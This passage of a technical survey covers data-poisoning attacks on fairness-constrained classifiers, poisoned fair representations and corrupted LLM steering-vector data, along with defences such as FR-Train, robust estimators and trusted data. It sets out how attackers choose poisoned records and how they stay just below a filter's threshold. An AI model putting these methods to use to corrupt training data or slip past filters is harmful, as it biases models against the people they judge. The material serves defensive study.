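| Sampling attack that uses the gap | not given | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Labelling attack that uses the gap | not given | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Under the sampling attack, a model constrained to a training gap of 0.01 had a test gap of about 0.37. The unconstrained model's gap was 0.26 under poisoning and 0.21 without it. Flipping labels added little, so an attacker who submits only genuine, correctly labelled records can do almost as much damage as one who also flips labels. With one poisoned record for every five clean ones, the constrained models were barely more accurate than always guessing the more common label. The results on Adult followed the same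 pattern.

A tighter constraint gives the poison more influence because it makes the model depend more on error rates in small subgroups. Black people with positive labels made up 7.2% of the clean training data, or about 152 of 2,111 records, and most of the poison went into this subgroup. If all 211 poisoned records were added to it, a model that classified every genuine record in the subgroup correctly and every poisoned one wrongly would have a measured error rate there of 211/363, or 58%. An unconstrained model can have that error rate and still fit its training data well overall, because the poison is only 9% of the data. Chang and colleagues found that unconstrained models got almost all of the poisoned records wrong and had a gap of 0.54 on the poisoned training data.

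A constrained model has to close this gap, either by fitting the poisoned records or by making more errors on white people with positive labels. The smaller δ is, the more of the gap it must close. The test data contain no poisoned records, but the model still makes the extra errors on white people. In the experiments, the attack reduced accuracy mostly for the white majority in constrained models and mostly for the minority in unconstrained ones.

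Points in small groups have the same leverage over linear constraints, because adding one point to a group of m moves the group's average by the point's distance from that average divided by m + 1. The size of the effect on COMPAS may be partly due to the experimental set-up, which removed the hard cases from the clean data and gave them to the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) extended such attacks to demographic parity and to attackers who modify features.

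An attacker who controls the training data can also bias a classifier that has no fairness constraint. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, attacked such classifiers, which received the protected attribute as an input. Their method adds examples whose label equals their group, choosing people for whom a stand-in model currently predicts the opposite label. With as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the difference in error rates between groups reached its maximum of 1 in four of twelve combinations of dataset and model. Accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 percentage points, which a developer would often notice. If z were excluded from the inputs, the attack would have to work through proxies.

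### Flipped labels and FR-Train

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested the covariance-constrained classifier from Zafar's group after flipping the labels of 10% of the training data. The flipped examples all had z = 1 and were chosen to reduce accuracy the most. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates (1 means equal rates), both measured on clean test data.

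| Method and training data | Synthetic | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, clean | 0.885, 0.409 | 0.674, 0.465 | 0.847, 0.328 |
| Logistic regression, poisoned | 0.819, 0.446 | 0.631, 0.454 | 0.819, 0.189 |
| Covariance constraint, clean | 0.806, 0.822 | 0.682, 0.777 | 0.826, 0.825 |
| Covariance constraint, poisoned | 0.760, 0.831 | 0.612, 0.794 | 0.801, 0.741 |
| FR-Train, clean | 0.807, 0.818 | 0.676, 0.838 | 0.824, 0.828 |
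| FR-Train, poisoned | 0.814, 0.827 | 0.670, 0.846 | 0.809, 0.847 |

Poisoning worsened the constrained classifier's trade-off between accuracy and equal acceptance rates on all three datasets. But ordinary logistic regression lost more accuracy than the constrained classifier on the synthetic data and Adult, so these results do not show that the constraint made the classifier more vulnerable to poisoning. Chang's experiments are better evidence for that.

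Label flipping also leaves the constrained direction unchanged, because the covariance depends on x and z but not on the label. The damage comes from fitting false labels. Label flipping would change Donini's constraint, which uses the averages of positively labelled examples only.

FR-Train trains the classifier against two other networks. One is trained to predict z from the classifier's output, and the other to distinguish training examples paired with the classifier's predictions from trusted examples paired with their true labels. If false labels have distorted the classifier's predictions, the second network can detect that they differ from the trusted labels. The classifier is trained to make both networks fail, with more weight on examples that look clean. On poisoned COMPAS data, accuracy was 0.670 with this weighting and 0.624 without it. Over ten further runs, accuracy averaged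 0.653 on COMPAS and 0.796 on Adult, so the published results were somewhat lucky.

FR-Train needs trusted data. In the synthetic experiment, a trusted set 5% the size of the training data was enough. A set of 0.1%, at most two examples, made the classifier worse until the researchers reduced the weight on the second network. For the real datasets, they paid online workers to label records and averaged up to 11 answers for each. FR-Train performed nearly as well with these labels as with the true ones. Relabeling protects only against false labels, because the workers judged each record from its listed features and could not tell whether an attacker had altered them.

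### Poisoned representations and directions

An attacker can also poison the network that produces the representation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, attacked four methods that train deep networks to hide a protected attribute. The attacker knows the network and may change the permitted features of some training examples, but not their labels or groups, and every changed value must stay within the range found in clean data. The aim is to increase

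s = (μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀ(S₀ + S₁)⁻¹(μ₀ − μ₁),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' average representations and S₀ and S₁ are their covariance matrices. This score is zero when the averages are equal, so it measures how far the representation is from linear guardedness. The attacker adjusts the poisoned examples until the gradient they produce in ordinary training points in the direction that raises s. Poisoning 5% of the training data was enough for an effective attack.

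Liu and colleagues also derive the minimum share of poisoned examples the attack needs. This share rises with the learning rate and gradient noise, and falls as the batch size grows. They assume that the network has already converged on clean data and that the poisoned gradients match the attacker's target on average. The result covers only this kind of attack, and a different kind might need fewer poisoned examples.

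No published study appears to have poisoned the data used to fit LEACE or INLP. The closest work from 2026 is *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, in which Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues corrupted the examples used to compute steering vectors. They computed each vector as a difference in average activations, as mean projection does to find its direction, but added it to the activations instead of projecting it out. They tested three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviors, such as power-seeking, and used 800 pairs of replies to estimate each vector.

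Steering still mostly worked when 10% to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Replacing pairs with random text or swapping their labels mainly shortened the steering vector and barely changed its direction. Replacing pairs with ones for another behavior changed the vector's direction and could make the model show that behavior as well.

These results do not carry over directly to erasure. Projection ignores a vector's length, so random label swaps should do it little harm. If a share q of the labels are wrong, the expected difference is (1 − 2q)u, which still points along u when q is below one half. Changing the vector's direction does much more harm. Two of the behaviors that Anderson and colleagues tested had vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.67. If those vectors were equally long, replacing 20% of one behavior's data pairs with the other's would turn the estimate by 12.6°. The turned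 vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true one, so steering would hardly change, but projecting it out would leave 22% of the true vector's length.

### Limiting the tilt

A designer can bound the damage that poisoned data does to a projection without knowing which data are poisoned. As with sampling error, the part of the true difference that remains after projection is equal and opposite to the part that remains of e, the error in the estimate. The remaining difference therefore cannot be longer than e. In the opening example, e has length 0.48 and the remaining difference has length 0.447.

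The designer can limit the error e by rejecting distant points. If every accepted point lies within a distance R of a fixed center, and a share ε of one group's points are poisoned, e is at most 2εR long. This assumes that the designer knows a limit on ε and can choose the center and R without relying on the poisoned data. The bound is weak in high dimensions, because genuine points lie far from their average and R must be large enough to accept them. With 768 independent coordinates of variance 1, a typical distance is √768, about 28. If R is 28, 5% poison allows an error of up to 2.8 standard deviations.

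Medians resist extreme values in one dimension, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that corruption in d dimensions can move the average by on the order of ε√d, along a direction that is hard to notice before projecting the data onto it. Robust estimators therefore look for directions with unusually high variance. In the opening example, the 50 points raise the variance of the second group's second coordinate from 1 to about 5.5. A filter can then remove or down-weight the points furthest out along that direction. According to *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (2018), this works only if ε is small enough to leave a large set of genuine points that resemble each other and lie close to the true average.

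For normally distributed data with a known covariance, robust estimators can reduce the error to the order of ε in any dimension, but they need a number of examples proportional to d/ε². With 4,096 dimensions and 10% poison, d/ε² is about 410,000, while Anderson and colleagues had 800 pairs. Most of the robust estimators they tried gave almost the same result as the ordinary average, and one often found no outliers. Using about ten times as many pairs did not change the results much.

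The exception was an estimator by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to points farther from the center of the data. It largely restored steering in most tests. But when the injected behavior resembled the intended one, it sometimes treated genuine examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to the attacker's. Under label swaps, it corrected the vector's length but not its angle, which would not help a projection.

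*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that an attacker who knows the filter can stay just below its threshold. Suppose the filter in the opening example accepts any variance up to 2. Fifty points at (1, 4.8) pass the filter and tilt the estimate by 12.9°, which leaves 22% of the true difference in place. The attack does half as much damage as it would without the filter.

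LEACE also uses the covariance matrix Σ of the representation, but it does not need an accurate Σ to protect against linear readers. With any invertible covariance matrix in place of Σ, the formula still makes the estimated Cov(h, z) zero. A poisoned Σ can make LEACE damage other features, but z stays linearly hidden if the difference in means is right. A designer with limited trusted data should therefore use it to estimate the means.

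Fitting the eraser on trusted data alone avoids the poisoned data but increases sampling error. In the earlier calculation from He's formula, the remaining difference had an AUROC of 0.55 with 100,000 examples. With 5,000 trusted examples, the AUROC would be about 0.71. A smaller trusted set can still serve as a check. In the opening example, 200 trusted people per group would be enough to detect the gap of 1 in h₁ − 2h₂, because the standard error would be 0.22. This assumes that the trusted people come from the population the policy will run on.

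When several organizations train a model together, a coordinator can instead give less weight to suspicious participants. *Fairis* (2026) uses each participant's fairness score to do this. Its tests had one attacker and two honest participants. On a Taiwanese credit dataset, it cut the attacker's weight by 77%, but the honest participants' fairness gaps stayed high under every method. On the Adult dataset, it gave the honest participants no advantage, because their own data produced such unfair models that the attacker did not stand out.
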